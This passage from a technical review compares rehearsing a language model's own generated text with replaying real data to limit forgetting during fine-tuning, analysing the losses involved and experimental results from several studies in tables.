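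Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that replacing the sampled token with an exact sum over the vocabulary at each position leaves the expected estimate of the KL divergence unchanged and never increases its variance. They also derive a matching estimator for the gradient. The sum removes the randomness in the next token but not in the text before it, so a KL loss can't make up for a rehearsal set that leaves out whole subjects.

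Marek and colleagues use this difference in noise, together with their small batches, to explain why the two losses performed differently on self-generated text. If they are right, the gap should narrow as the number of fresh samples grows. If the developer instead repeats a small, fixed set of samples, most openings in it occur only once, so the next-token loss is lowest when the model has memorised the one continuation that follows each. The KL loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the reference model's, however often the developer repeats the text.

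### When a model's own samples do change it

When samples are drawn at a lower temperature, the average changes are no longer zero. At a temperature of 0.7, "city", "port" and "town" appear in about 69, 26 and 5 per cent of samples. A model that still predicts 60, 30 and 10 per cent therefore receives average changes of +0.09, −0.04 and −0.05. Adding top-p sampling at 0.9 removes "town", and the changes become +0.13, −0.03 and −0.10. The SA-SFT paper lists a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 as its default settings.

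Li and colleagues calculate that if the model could fit every position exactly and the developer didn't truncate the samples, such training would end with all the logits multiplied by $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. The model would become more confident in whatever it already preferred, whether that was a correct answer, an error or a bias.

Training a model on its own samples can be useful. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled programs from a model with altered temperature and truncation, then fine-tuned the model on them without checking whether they worked. Six models improved on a test of programming problems. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on its own unchecked answers, generating new ones each round. With a sampling temperature that started low and increased to 1, its average score on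 six mathematics tests rose from 38.2 to 55.0.

The score also rose to 44.6 with the temperature fixed at 1, although the zero-gradient argument predicts no systematic change. The argument assumes that the loss is summed over the tokens of each answer, but Li and colleagues' code divided it by the number of tokens in each batch. Dividing by length gives each token in a short answer more weight. For example, if a model gives one-token and two-token answers with equal probability, the average update makes the one-token answer more likely. Li and colleagues don't claim that this caused the improvement, and reporting the best checkpoint from a run can also raise a score. The bias doesn't arise for Marek and colleagues, who sample texts of a fixed length, but it could affect rehearsal with dialogues of varying length.

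Filtering also changes the distribution. When the developer discards wrong answers, or has other models pick the best of nine as Ding and Wang do, the selection adds information from outside the model, so the remaining text can teach it something new. SSR's clustering, which favours typical examples, has a milder effect.

### Damage, repair and outside text

Rehearsing unfiltered samples drawn at temperature 1 keeps a model as it was when it generated them. Suppose a chat model could solve 80 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems, and fine-tuning reduced this to 50 per cent. If the developer samples answers from the fine-tuned model, about half will be wrong, and rehearsing them will keep the model at 50 per cent during later training. Adding more samples won't restore the lost accuracy, because they all come from the same distribution.

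Repairing a model requires samples from a checkpoint saved before the damage. The model in training then differs from the one that wrote the text, so the average gradient pulls it back towards the earlier predictions. SSR's stored answers have the same effect on a skill that later training has weakened. Regenerating all the data from the latest model would remove this protection because, according to the analysis by Li and colleagues, the pull depends on the difference between the two models' weights, which disappears if the generator is updated along with the model in training.

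With real data, by contrast, the average gradient is the gradient of the KL divergence from the distribution of real text. It is zero at the reference model only if that model has already fitted the text as well as it can. Pretraining normally stops before that point, and chat training then moves the model further away. The model can therefore keep learning from replayed real data, and can recover a lost skill without an old checkpoint. But replaying real data can also pull a chat model towards writing raw documents, even if the developer wanted to keep its conversational behaviour.

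Text from another model has the same drawback. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents without access to the model's original training data. To preserve its chat abilities, the team collected public prompts and had Qwen3-8B itself answer them, and they describe the result as a forward KL regulariser. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved those abilities less well. The larger model may well have written better answers, but they came from a different distribution, so imitating them would shift the smaller model's distribution even before it had lost any abilities.

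With KL loss, outside text need not have this effect. The target at every position is the reference model's own distribution, so the gradient is zero at the starting point whoever wrote the text. Marek and colleagues note that, with substitute data, the next-token loss trains the model to predict the new text, while the KL loss only penalises changes in its predictions. But this also means that the model can't learn new information from real data, because the text determines only the contexts in which training compares the two models, not the targets.

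### How much a sample leaves out

A finite sample can miss a rare skill entirely. If a fraction $p$ of the model's texts exercise a skill, the probability that none of $n$ independent samples does so is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

The chance of leaving out a skill that appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts is about 37 per cent with 1,000 samples and about 0.005 per cent with 10,000. If a model had 1,000 such skills, a set of 1,000 texts would leave out 368 of them on average. Even a set of 10,000, the size that Sun and colleagues used for SA-SFT, would leave out a skill that appears in 1 of every 100,000 texts about 90 per cent of the time.

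The same arithmetic applies to a random selection of real data, so it doesn't count against self-generated text in particular. But $p$ may be lower for self-generated text, since a subject may appear less often in a model's output than in its training corpus, and sampling at a lower temperature makes rare choices even rarer. On the other hand, a developer can generate more text whenever there is computing time to spare. They can also prompt for skills they know matter, as SSR does, but this doesn't help with skills that nobody has thought to list.

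A skill that is missing from the rehearsal set can still survive, because skills share parameters. A two-weight model that Li and colleagues use to study a related question shows how. Given a number $x$, the model answers "yes" with probability $\sigma(ax+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Rehearsing its answer at $x=1$ fixes the sum $a+b$. Rehearsing its answer at $x=2$ as well fixes both weights, and therefore the answer at every other input.

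Rehearsing only one input gives incomplete protection. The weights can change from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.5, -0.5)$ without affecting the answer at $x=1$, while the probability of "yes" at $x=0$ falls from 50 to 38 per cent. A language model has billions of weights, and no practical rehearsal set will constrain them all. Almost every text involves grammar, spelling and basic reasoning, so most samples should help preserve them. An isolated fact, such as an obscure painter's birthplace, probably has much less in common with other text, so it has a greater need for its own example.

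### A game in which errors come back

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask more abstractly whether a learner that sees its own output among its examples can still learn to generate correctly. They build on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary secretly chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known class of languages. It then reveals valid strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a string, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings are valid and new. In the version with replay, the adversary may also show the learner its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without marking them as replayed.

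The answer depends on the size of the class. A class is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Racca and colleagues show that the generator can still eventually succeed for every countable class. Their algorithm ignores any example that matches one of its own earlier outputs. It also avoids producing certain strings that would distinguish one candidate language from another, so any such string among the examples must be genuine. For some uncountable classes, replay prevents a generator from succeeding when it otherwise could. In the class they construct, a single replayed string is enough to make the generator fail.

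A stricter standard requires the generator to succeed after a number of distinct examples that may depend on the language but not on the order in which the examples arrive. Every countable class meets this standard without replay, but some do not with replay. The proof uses one language containing all the positive integers, and others that each contain the integers from 1 to some limit, together with zero and all the negative integers.

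The adversary shows the generator the numbers from 1 to $d$, where $d$ is large enough that the generator must succeed by then if the language is the positive numbers. The generator must therefore produce a new positive number, which the adversary shows it as the next example, and this repeats forever. But the same sequence could arise if the language stopped at $d$, in which case every one of those outputs was an error that the adversary fed back. No generator can be right in both cases, because it can't distinguish its own returned errors from real examples.

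The uncountable classes where success is impossible have little direct bearing on real models. Computer programs are finite strings of symbols, so the languages they can define form a countable class. The guarantee for countable classes, however, sets no limit on how long success may take. Racca and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out loss functions, gradients and transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The setting also assumes an adversary and exact copies of past outputs, whereas a developer who uses self-generated rehearsal chooses the examples and knows which ones the model wrote.

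The generator in the game also keeps a complete record of every example it has received, so it cannot forget. A replayed string therefore adds no information, and the algorithm can ignore it without loss. A neural network keeps only its weights, which can lose information when the network is trained on a new task. Text that the network wrote before that training can still contain the lost information.

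## Experiments that compare self-generated with real replay

Language models have usually kept about as much skill by rehearsing their own text as by replaying original training examples. LAMOL's generated examples did slightly worse than the same quantity of real ones. In later experiments, generated examples matched or outperformed real ones, and most of the advantage seems to come from the answers in the rehearsal data rather than the questions.

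### Replaying a corpus the researchers still had

Marek and colleagues trained a very small language model (2 million parameters) on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. Each problem was a short string such as "add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6". Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Ordinary training wiped out the model's accuracy on old tasks, while self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting.

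Arithmetic strings are unusually easy to replace because their format never varies and a model that has mastered addition will write correct sums. Marek and colleagues describe the generated examples as looking exactly like the training data, so replaying real examples could hardly have worked better.

Their comparison on natural text is more demanding. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Having the corpus let them rehearse either real documents or documents that the model had written. With KL loss, rehearsing either kind of text held forgetting to a minimum, and next-token loss did only slightly worse. Restricting how the model could change worked less well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added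 to them, learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more.

The tie between real and generated text is encouraging, but the settings made a tie more likely. The replay loss had ten times the weight of the new-task loss, and the learning rate was low, both to minimise forgetting. Under these conditions, either kind of text could come close to the best possible result, and weaker rehearsal might have revealed a difference. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

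The generated texts had another advantage. Each began with the corpus identifier, which released models usually lack, so the model always sampled from the distribution that the researchers later tested.

### When generated examples scored higher than real ones

Huang and colleagues tested SSR, in which the original model writes new questions from a few real demonstrations and the latest model answers them. They trained Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on tasks from the public collection Super-NaturalInstructions. One sequence had five tasks: answering questions, writing questions, judging the sentiment of product reviews, summarising Reddit posts, and translating talks from English to Spanish. Each task had 2,000 training examples and 500 test examples. A longer sequence added five more.

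The scores below use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Final scores are averages over all tasks, out of 100. The "change" columns show how much a task's score changed, on average, from just after the model learned it to the end of training, excluding the last task. The five-task figures are also averaged over three task orders.

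| Training | Rehearsal examples per old task | Five tasks: final score | Five tasks: change | Ten tasks: final score | Ten tasks: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 0 | 19.0 | −42.4 | 17.3 | −53.6 |
| Real examples, 1% | 20 | 49.7 | −4.0 | 60.6 | −5.7 |
| Real examples, 10% | 200 | 50.3 | −3.0 | 61.5 | −4.0 |
| SSR | 200 generated | 52.2 | −0.8 | 63.2 | −1.6 |
| All tasks together | – | 53.1 | – | 64.7 | – |

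A final score can be high because the model learned each task well or because it lost little afterwards. The two can be separated. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is the score on task $i$ after stage $j$, and $B$ is the change on old tasks, then for $T$ tasks

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i^{(T)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i^{(i)} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,B.$$

The first term on the right is the average score at the moment of learning. For five tasks it is 52.9 without rehearsal, 52.7 with 10 per cent real replay and 52.8 with SSR. The model learned the tasks about equally well in all three cases, so SSR's lead of 1.8 points over real replay comes from forgetting less. For ten tasks, SSR scored slightly lower than real replay at the moment of learning (64.6 against 65.1) but made up the difference by forgetting less.

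Both methods rehearse the same number of examples, 200 for each old task, so the last of the five stages mixes 800 rehearsal examples with 2,000 new ones.

SSR also uses real data, though, because its demonstrations come from a pool of 20 real examples per task. The 1 per cent row is the right comparison for a developer who has kept only 20 examples per task. Replaying those examples directly gave a score of 49.7 on the five tasks, and using them as prompts for 200 generated examples gave 52.2.

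Two other models gave similar results on the five tasks. SSR beat replaying 10 per cent of the real examples by 2.1 points on Llama-2-7b-chat and by 1.6 points on Alpaca-7b. The ten-task results, which come from a single task order, vary more. On Llama-2-7b-chat, SSR scored 63.3, higher than joint training on all tasks (62.7). On Alpaca-7b, it scored 60.2, only 0.2 points above replaying 1 per cent of the real examples and 3.4 points below joint training (63.6).

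In some of these runs, models unexpectedly did worse with more real replay. With ten tasks, raising it from 1 to 10 per cent lowered the final score of the Llama chat model from 60.7 to 58.5, and that of Alpaca-7b from 60.0 to 58.9. In one of the three five-task orders, 1 per cent also beat 10 per cent on all three models. Some of this may be chance, but the pattern recurs across models, which suggests that something about the real examples hurt performance.

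### Old questions with new answers

The stored answers are the most likely reason that replaying real examples did worse. Huang and colleagues tested this by having the latest model re-answer the 200 real questions from each old task. Replaying those questions with the new answers worked better than replaying the complete real examples. SSR, which also generates the questions, usually scored between the two but sometimes scored highest. When they instead kept the answers that the original model had drafted from the demonstrations, the final score fell and forgetting increased.

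These experiments are poor evidence that generated questions are better than real ones. When the answers to both were regenerated, the real questions were usually at least as good. SSR beat standard replay because it replaced the old answers with ones the trained model would give.

It is less clear why the model's own answers should work better than the correct ones, especially since ROUGE-L measures overlap with human references. Huang and colleagues point out that the training loss fell more slowly with real examples. The model gave the generated examples a higher probability, and they think this smooths the differences between datasets and leads to a better solution.

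The theory of rehearsal supports part of this account. Training on a model's own samples does not, on average, push it in any direction until the model starts to change, whereas training on a stored answer immediately pushes it towards that answer's wording. The reference summary of a Reddit post, for example, is only one of many acceptable summaries. A regenerated summary also draws on what the model learned from all 2,000 training examples, rather than the wording of one. If this account is right, the advantage of regenerated answers should be largest for open-ended tasks and smallest for tasks with one short correct answer.

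Regenerated answers also repeat the model's mistakes, which real answers could correct. In SSR's experiments the model had just trained on every task with good data, so its answers were probably about as good as they would ever be. The result may not hold for a model that was never good at the old task.

Other work on self-generated rehearsal adds less to the comparison with real data. Wang and colleagues report that SERS, their template-based method, reduced forgetting by over 2 percentage points compared with other methods that generate their rehearsal data, so this margin can't be added to SSR's lead over real replay. In 2024, Resta and Bacciu built replay memories for machine translation from a model's own output, which shows that the idea isn't limited to general-purpose chat models.

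### Probabilities as targets

A developer who keeps the old questions can use the frozen model to regenerate the answers and also to supply its full probabilities for each token, as in the KL loss. In *Stabilizing Language Models under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what those probabilities add. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who analysed training on a model's own answers.

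One method keeps a small set of real prompts from each old task, but no answers. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the current model writes one answer to each prompt. The model in training then learns the new task while matching the frozen copy's probabilities at each token of those answers. The rehearsal is only partly self-generated because the prompts are real.

The main experiments used a masked diffusion language model with 219 million parameters, which fills in hidden words in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Each task consisted of a few facts phrased in many ways, and the test prompts used phrasings absent from training. In a two-task experiment, Li and colleagues compared soft targets (the frozen model's probabilities) with hard targets (the words it wrote). The prompts, generated answers and training schedule were identical, so only the kind of target differed.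 They also ran a version that replayed the real prompts with their real answers.

The table gives the final average loss over all tasks and, in brackets, how much the loss on old tasks rose after the model learned them. Lower is better for both. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Experiment | Real answers | Generated, hard targets | Generated, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 0.336 (0.078) | 0.291 (0.085) | 0.237 (−0.006) |
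| Four tasks | 1.138 (0.379) | 1.321 (0.887) | 1.114 (0.674) |
| Four tasks, reversed | 1.102 (0.070) | 0.906 (0.255) | 0.891 (0.505) |
| Three tasks with other facts | 1.090 (0.297) | 0.719 (0.075) | 0.527 (0.004) |
| Three tasks with other facts, reversed | 0.913 (0.312) | 0.710 (0.294) | 0.438 (0.116) |

The strongest evidence for soft over hard targets comes from the two-task experiment, where soft targets gave a lower final loss in all three runs. The longer experiments are less controlled because each version of the model generates its own rehearsal data at later stages, but soft targets still had the lowest average loss every time.

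The evidence against real answers is weaker than the averages suggest. In the two-task experiment, one bad run accounts for nearly all of the gap between real answers and hard generated ones (0.467 against 0.339). The losses in the other two runs were almost identical (0.280 against 0.277, and 0.262 against 0.258). Runs also vary widely in the longer experiments, where the standard error of the loss reaches 0.51.

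Real answers led to the least forgetting in both four-task experiments, by a wide margin when the task order was reversed. The final loss was still higher than with soft targets because the model learned the last task less well. In the reversed order, its loss on that task was 2.125 with real answers and 0.738 with soft targets. Learning less of a new task tends to disturb the old ones less, so the real answers may not be the only cause of the low forgetting.

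Li and colleagues also compared the methods on TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks, including summarising meetings, completing code and answering science questions. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, and allowed a total of only 50 old examples across all the old tasks. The average final score was 59.7 without replay, 62.6 with stored real examples and 64.5 with their method.

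Another method in the same test had the model write several answers to old prompts, selected among them by comparing them with the real answers, and trained on those selected. It scored 62.7, almost the same as stored real examples. This suggests that on TRACE, regenerating the answers did little by itself, and the frozen model's probabilities may explain the new method's higher score. The new method's lead of 1.9 points over real replay is close to SSR's, but it is uncertain because the standard deviation across three runs was 1.8 points for the new method and 2.5 for real replay. The methods also differed in how they chose prompts and how much computing they used.

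### Keeping the form of an answer and losing the skill

Average loss and word overlap can both fail to show that a model has lost a skill. Li and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and then on summarisation and creative writing. For rehearsal, they kept 64 of the mathematics prompts and used soft targets on the generated answers. Every training solution had a fixed marker before the final number, so the researchers could check separately whether a model kept the format and whether it got the answer right.

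| Model | Right answers after learning | Right answers at the end, no rehearsal | Right answers at the end, rehearsal | Correct format at the end, no rehearsal | Correct format at the end, rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 26.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 0.4% | 88.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 46.2% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 0.3% | 89.4% |

Rehearsal preserved the format almost perfectly but did little to preserve mathematical ability. The smaller model gave more right answers with rehearsal, but the gain could have been due to chance. The larger model did worse with rehearsal than without it in all three runs.

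The 64 examples are enough to preserve the format, which is the same in every solution, but they cover very little of the reasoning, which differs from problem to problem. The frozen model's solutions were also often wrong, since it solved fewer than half of the problems even at its best. Rehearsal worked far better in an earlier run with a 4-billion-parameter model, which got 74.3 per cent of answers right after rehearsal and 8.4 per cent without it. But Li and colleagues did not repeat that run, and they say it isn't evidence that the gain would persist when all the weights are trained.

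None of these mathematics runs included real replay, so 64 real solutions might have failed in the same way. The result still shows why comparing loss alone can make a rehearsal method look better than it is.

Huang and colleagues compared how well real and generated rehearsal preserve broader skills. They took Alpaca-7b, whose training instructions are public, and trained it on the same five tasks. To test its general ability to follow instructions, they had ChatGPT judge its responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Alpaca-7b's win rate was 21.1 per cent before the new training and 8.8 per cent after training without rehearsal. It was 19.5 per cent after replay of 1 per cent of the real data, 20.1 per cent after replay of 10 per cent, and 19.7 per cent after SSR. Real and generated examples thus preserved most of the ability, and did so about equally well.

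The results were worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Accuracy fell from 41.0 to 34.1 per cent without rehearsal, and to between 36.4 and 37.1 per cent with any of the three kinds. Alpaca-7b probably acquired most of this knowledge when Meta pretrained the underlying Llama model. The rehearsal data repeated or imitated only its instruction-tuning data, so real and generated examples left a similar gap.

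### How few examples are enough

Most of the benefit of replay comes from the first few examples. In SSR's five-task experiment, 20 real examples per old task raised the final score from 19.0 to 49.7, and another 180 added only 0.6 points. A developer with even a tiny sample of the old data can therefore prevent most of the forgetting without generating anything, which leaves only three or four points for self-generated rehearsal to recover.

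For pretraining data, the relevant quantity is the share of old text in the fine-tuning mixture. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), by Bethune and colleagues, derives formulas for how forgetting depends on this mixing. SSR's experiments on narrow tasks can't show how much old text is enough for a whole corpus, since 20 examples may represent sentiment analysis fairly well but not the web.

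SSR's final score kept rising when Huang and colleagues generated more than the default 200 examples per task, but training took longer.

More examples don't help if the model has too few rehearsal steps to learn from them. Li and colleagues varied the number of old prompts from 4 to 120 per task while holding the number of rehearsal steps fixed. Each task had four facts, so the smallest set had one prompt per fact, but the model forgot no more with it than with 64 prompts. Using all 120 prompts raised the final average loss from 0.894 to 1.432 in one task order and from 0.463 to 0.759 in the other. With a larger set, each prompt comes up less often. These figures come from a single run per setting.

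### When a separate model generates the data

The results so far depend on a language model's ability to write its own rehearsal examples. The comparison with real replay comes out differently when another network has to supply them, as an experiment with images shows. In *LoRA-Loop*, Wang, Kim and Betke (2025) trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on 11 image datasets in turn. CLIP can't generate images, so the image generator Stable Diffusion produced the rehearsal pictures.

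Stable Diffusion had trouble with fine distinctions. When prompted for a particular type of aircraft, it often drew a plausible plane with the wrong tail or engines. To correct this, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters for the generator on two real images of each class. They then compared replay of the adapted generator's images with direct replay of real images.

| Replay data | Final accuracy on the learned tasks | Accuracy on tasks not yet learned | Storage |
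|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted generator | 85.0% | 68.9% | – |
| Adapted generator | 85.9% | 69.0% | 31 MB |
| 2 real images per class | 86.9% | 69.0% | 119 MB |
| 4 real images per class | 87.7% | 68.9% | 189 MB |
| 8 real images per class | 88.1% | 68.8% | 328 MB |

Real images were better by 1.0 to 2.2 points. The row with two images per class is especially informative because those images also trained the adapters. With SSR, generating many examples from a few real ones worked better than replaying those few, but here it worked worse.

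The number of images may explain part of the difference. By default, LoRA-Loop keeps only the best of eight generated images per class at each stage, so there were more real images. The generator's errors probably matter too. In SSR's experiments, Llama-2 had learned the old tasks and could use that training to answer the generated questions. Stable Diffusion had never learned to tell the aircraft apart, and two pictures of each were not enough to teach it.

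The generated images had advantages in storage and privacy, since the developer keeps small adapters instead of a growing collection of pictures. The generated images also preserved CLIP's accuracy on tasks it hadn't yet trained on about as well as real images did.

### When the network has no room left

Neither real nor generated text can prevent forgetting in a network with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues demonstrated this by training models of 6 million parameters on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. No mixture produced a low loss in both languages, even though the models were trained on both from the start and so had no earlier task to forget.

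They then fine-tuned two pretrained models of this size on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. One had trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, about 120 million in total, and it improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The other had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 billion in total, and it could improve in Spanish only by getting somewhat worse in English. Changing the strength of the penalty only moved it along that trade-off.

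Earlier studies cited by Marek and colleagues estimate that a modern language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a network with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. After training on 100 billion tokens, it has probably filled that space with whatever lowers its loss the most, so anything new has to replace some of it.

A broader set of runs varied the size of the model, the length of pretraining and the strength of the penalty. Each run continued until the model reached a fixed target loss on Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small and heavily pretrained models forgot less but never reached the target, so those runs would look successful if only forgetting were measured.

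As long as a network has some spare capacity, adding more reduces forgetting less than replay does. Marek and colleagues took models of different sizes that had the same loss after pretraining and fine-tuned them on mathematics. They measured forgetting by the share of the pretraining tokens that would have given the same loss on the old text. A value of 90 per cent means that fine-tuning raised this loss to what it would have been with 10 per cent fewer tokens. Larger models forgot less, but adding real pretraining text with a KL loss reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.

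It isn't clear how close released models are to being full. The best use of a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but small models take less computing to run, so some developers train them on as many as 60,000. That is well beyond the ratio for the heavily trained model in this experiment. However, Marek and colleagues used size and pretraining loss as proxies instead of measuring how much information the networks stored. Most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer, and nearly all learned just one new task, so it isn't known when a much larger model would run out of room.

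### Faster training with replay

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects forgetting. To isolate its effect, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English and fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Both with and without replay, the models forgot less when the learning rate was high in pretraining and low in fine-tuning. A developer who starts from a released model can change only the fine-tuning rate.

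Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. Once the steps are small enough, the model follows nearly the same path regardless of their size, so halving the rate doubles the training time without further reducing forgetting.

When Marek and colleagues used replay, mixing old and new text in the same batch, the model could take large steps without the forgetting they would otherwise cause, and it reached the target on Spanish much sooner. Processing the old text added some computing time, but the reduction in steps saved more. For a developer with a limited budget, this saving may be as good a reason to use replay as retention.

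### What real replay can do for the new task

Real pretraining text can also help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from one of three new domains. They measured success only by loss on the new domain, not by what the model retained.

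To put a value on a lower loss, they converted it into an amount of data. They trained models by a fixed procedure on different amounts of data from the new domain and fitted a curve $\hat{L}(D)$ that predicts the loss from the number of tokens $D$. Reading the curve backwards gives the amount of data that corresponds to any loss. If fine-tuning ends at loss $\ell_0$ without replay and $\ell_1$ with it, the gain in data efficiency is

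$$\frac{\hat{L}^{-1}(\ell_1)}{\hat{L}^{-1}(\ell_0)}.$$

With the best amount of replay, this gain was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for computer code. A model that replayed web text while learning from 4 million tokens of instructions did as well as one without replay would with about 7.5 million. Code gained the least and tolerated the least replay, perhaps because it differed most from the web text, which had been filtered to remove code.

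Whenever Kotha and Liang added replay to fine-tuning, they shortened pretraining by the same number of steps. The model saw some of the web text later but no more of it overall, so extra web text can't explain the gain. They suggest two reasons replay could help. It slightly reduces a burst of instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from fitting the noise in a small dataset. The benefit also depended on how new the domain was to the model. When they moved three quarters of the code data into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

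The experiments used only real text, so they don't show whether self-generated text would have the same effect. A model's own text might work just as well if replay helps by stabilizing training, but it would be a poorer substitute if the model is still learning something useful from real web pages.

Kotha and Liang also tried replay with 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family, using public text in place of the secret training data. Mixing general instructions into training on web navigation improved accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent, more than adding examples from another web-navigation dataset did. Mixing general web text into training on 200 million tokens of Basque improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2 per cent. Text that only roughly matched the original training data was therefore enough to help with the new tasks.

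## Experiments on released chat models whose training data is secret

When a chat model's training data is secret, researchers can't measure how close self-generated text comes to the original data. They compare it with substitute data instead, usually a public collection of dialogues. The one fixed standard is the model's score before the new training. If the fine-tuned model still matches that score, replaying the original data could hardly have prevented more forgetting on that test. If the score has dropped, researchers can't tell whether replaying the original data would have prevented the drop.

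### Five chat models and a public rival

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest comparison to test SA-SFT, in which the model writes dialogues with itself before the new training. They fine-tuned five chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, on the same five kinds of task as in the SSR experiments. Some runs used only the 10,000 task examples. Others added 10,000 dialogues, either from the public datasets Alpaca or UltraChat or from the model itself. They ran every version twice on each model, once training all the weights and once using LoRA.

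Five tests measured what the models had kept. GSM8K covers school mathematics, and MMLU covers general knowledge. IFEval gives instructions and uses a program to check whether the model followed them, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case. MedText scores medical writing by its word overlap with a reference text. The fifth test uses exam questions from the Chinese part of AGIEval.

Llama-3-8B solved 75.8 per cent of the GSM8K problems before the new training and 65.6 per cent after LoRA training on the tasks alone. Adding UltraChat raised this to 70.1 per cent, and adding the model's own dialogues raised it to 74.2 per cent. Averaged over all five models and both kinds of training, the scores fall in the same order on every test.

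| Test | Before | Tasks alone | With UltraChat | With own dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.2 | 46.6 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 60.1 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| IFEval | 58.7 | 30.3 | 45.7 | 50.7 |
| MedText | 25.5 | 23.6 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| AGIEval | 38.9 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 37.6 |

The table leaves out Alpaca because its Llama-3-8B scores on GSM8K and IFEval are identical in both kinds of training, which looks like a copying error.

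Sun and colleagues' results contradict their claim that SA-SFT keeps performance "comparable to the original model" across all 50 combinations of model, test and kind of training. Llama-3-8B's score on AGIEval fell from 39.0 to about 30 with either full training or LoRA. On IFEval, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 44.6 to 25.1 with full training and to 28.7 with LoRA, and Llama-2-13B's score fell from 46.0 to 24.8 with full training.

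The results support the weaker claim that training with the model's own dialogues usually works better than using UltraChat or training on the tasks alone. The model's own dialogues gave a better score than the tasks alone in 49 of the 50 combinations and the same score in the other. They beat UltraChat in 39, tied in 3 and lost in 8. Many of these margins are a few tenths of a point, and Sun and colleagues give no error bars, so the lead over UltraChat is less certain than the count suggests.

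The losses on IFEval may be due more to the prompt than to the method. The Llama 2 models wrote their dialogues from the everyday-life prompt, which covers a narrow range of subjects. Qwen2.5-7B, which used its chat template instead, lost almost nothing with LoRA. Its GSM8K score went from 82.0 to 82.1, and its IFEval score from 74.1 to 73.6.

Adding the model's own dialogues did not lower the average score on the new tasks, which was 50.3 with them and 49.3 without. Two thirds of the difference comes from one model that did unusually badly when trained on the tasks alone, though Sun and colleagues interpret it as faster learning. But when they varied the number of dialogues for Llama-3-8B, the score on the new tasks dropped sharply above 1.25 generated dialogues per new example.

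### Whose dialogues, and about what

If self-generated text works because it comes from the same model, text from a different model should work less well, even if that model is better. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B with LoRA on the same tasks, each time with 10,000 dialogues from a different generator. The table also shows their earlier runs with UltraChat and with no dialogues. The last column also includes MedText.

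| Source of the added dialogues | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | AGIEval | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.8 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 39.0 | 53.6 |
| None | 65.6 | 64.7 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3-8B itself | 74.2 | 65.3 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.8 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 29.2 | 50.4 |
| UltraChat | 70.1 | 65.3 | 62.7 | 26.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 60.8 | 55.9 | 26.4 | 47.0 |
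| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.8 | 61.0 | 53.6 | 26.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.3 | 60.3 | 54.3 | 25.6 | 43.3 |

Among the generators, Llama-3-8B's own text protected it best on four of the five tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that better text can't make up for a mismatch in style. The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model only weakly supports this, since the two averages differ by only 0.2 points and the larger model's text protected Llama-3-8B better on IFEval. UltraChat also did nearly as well.

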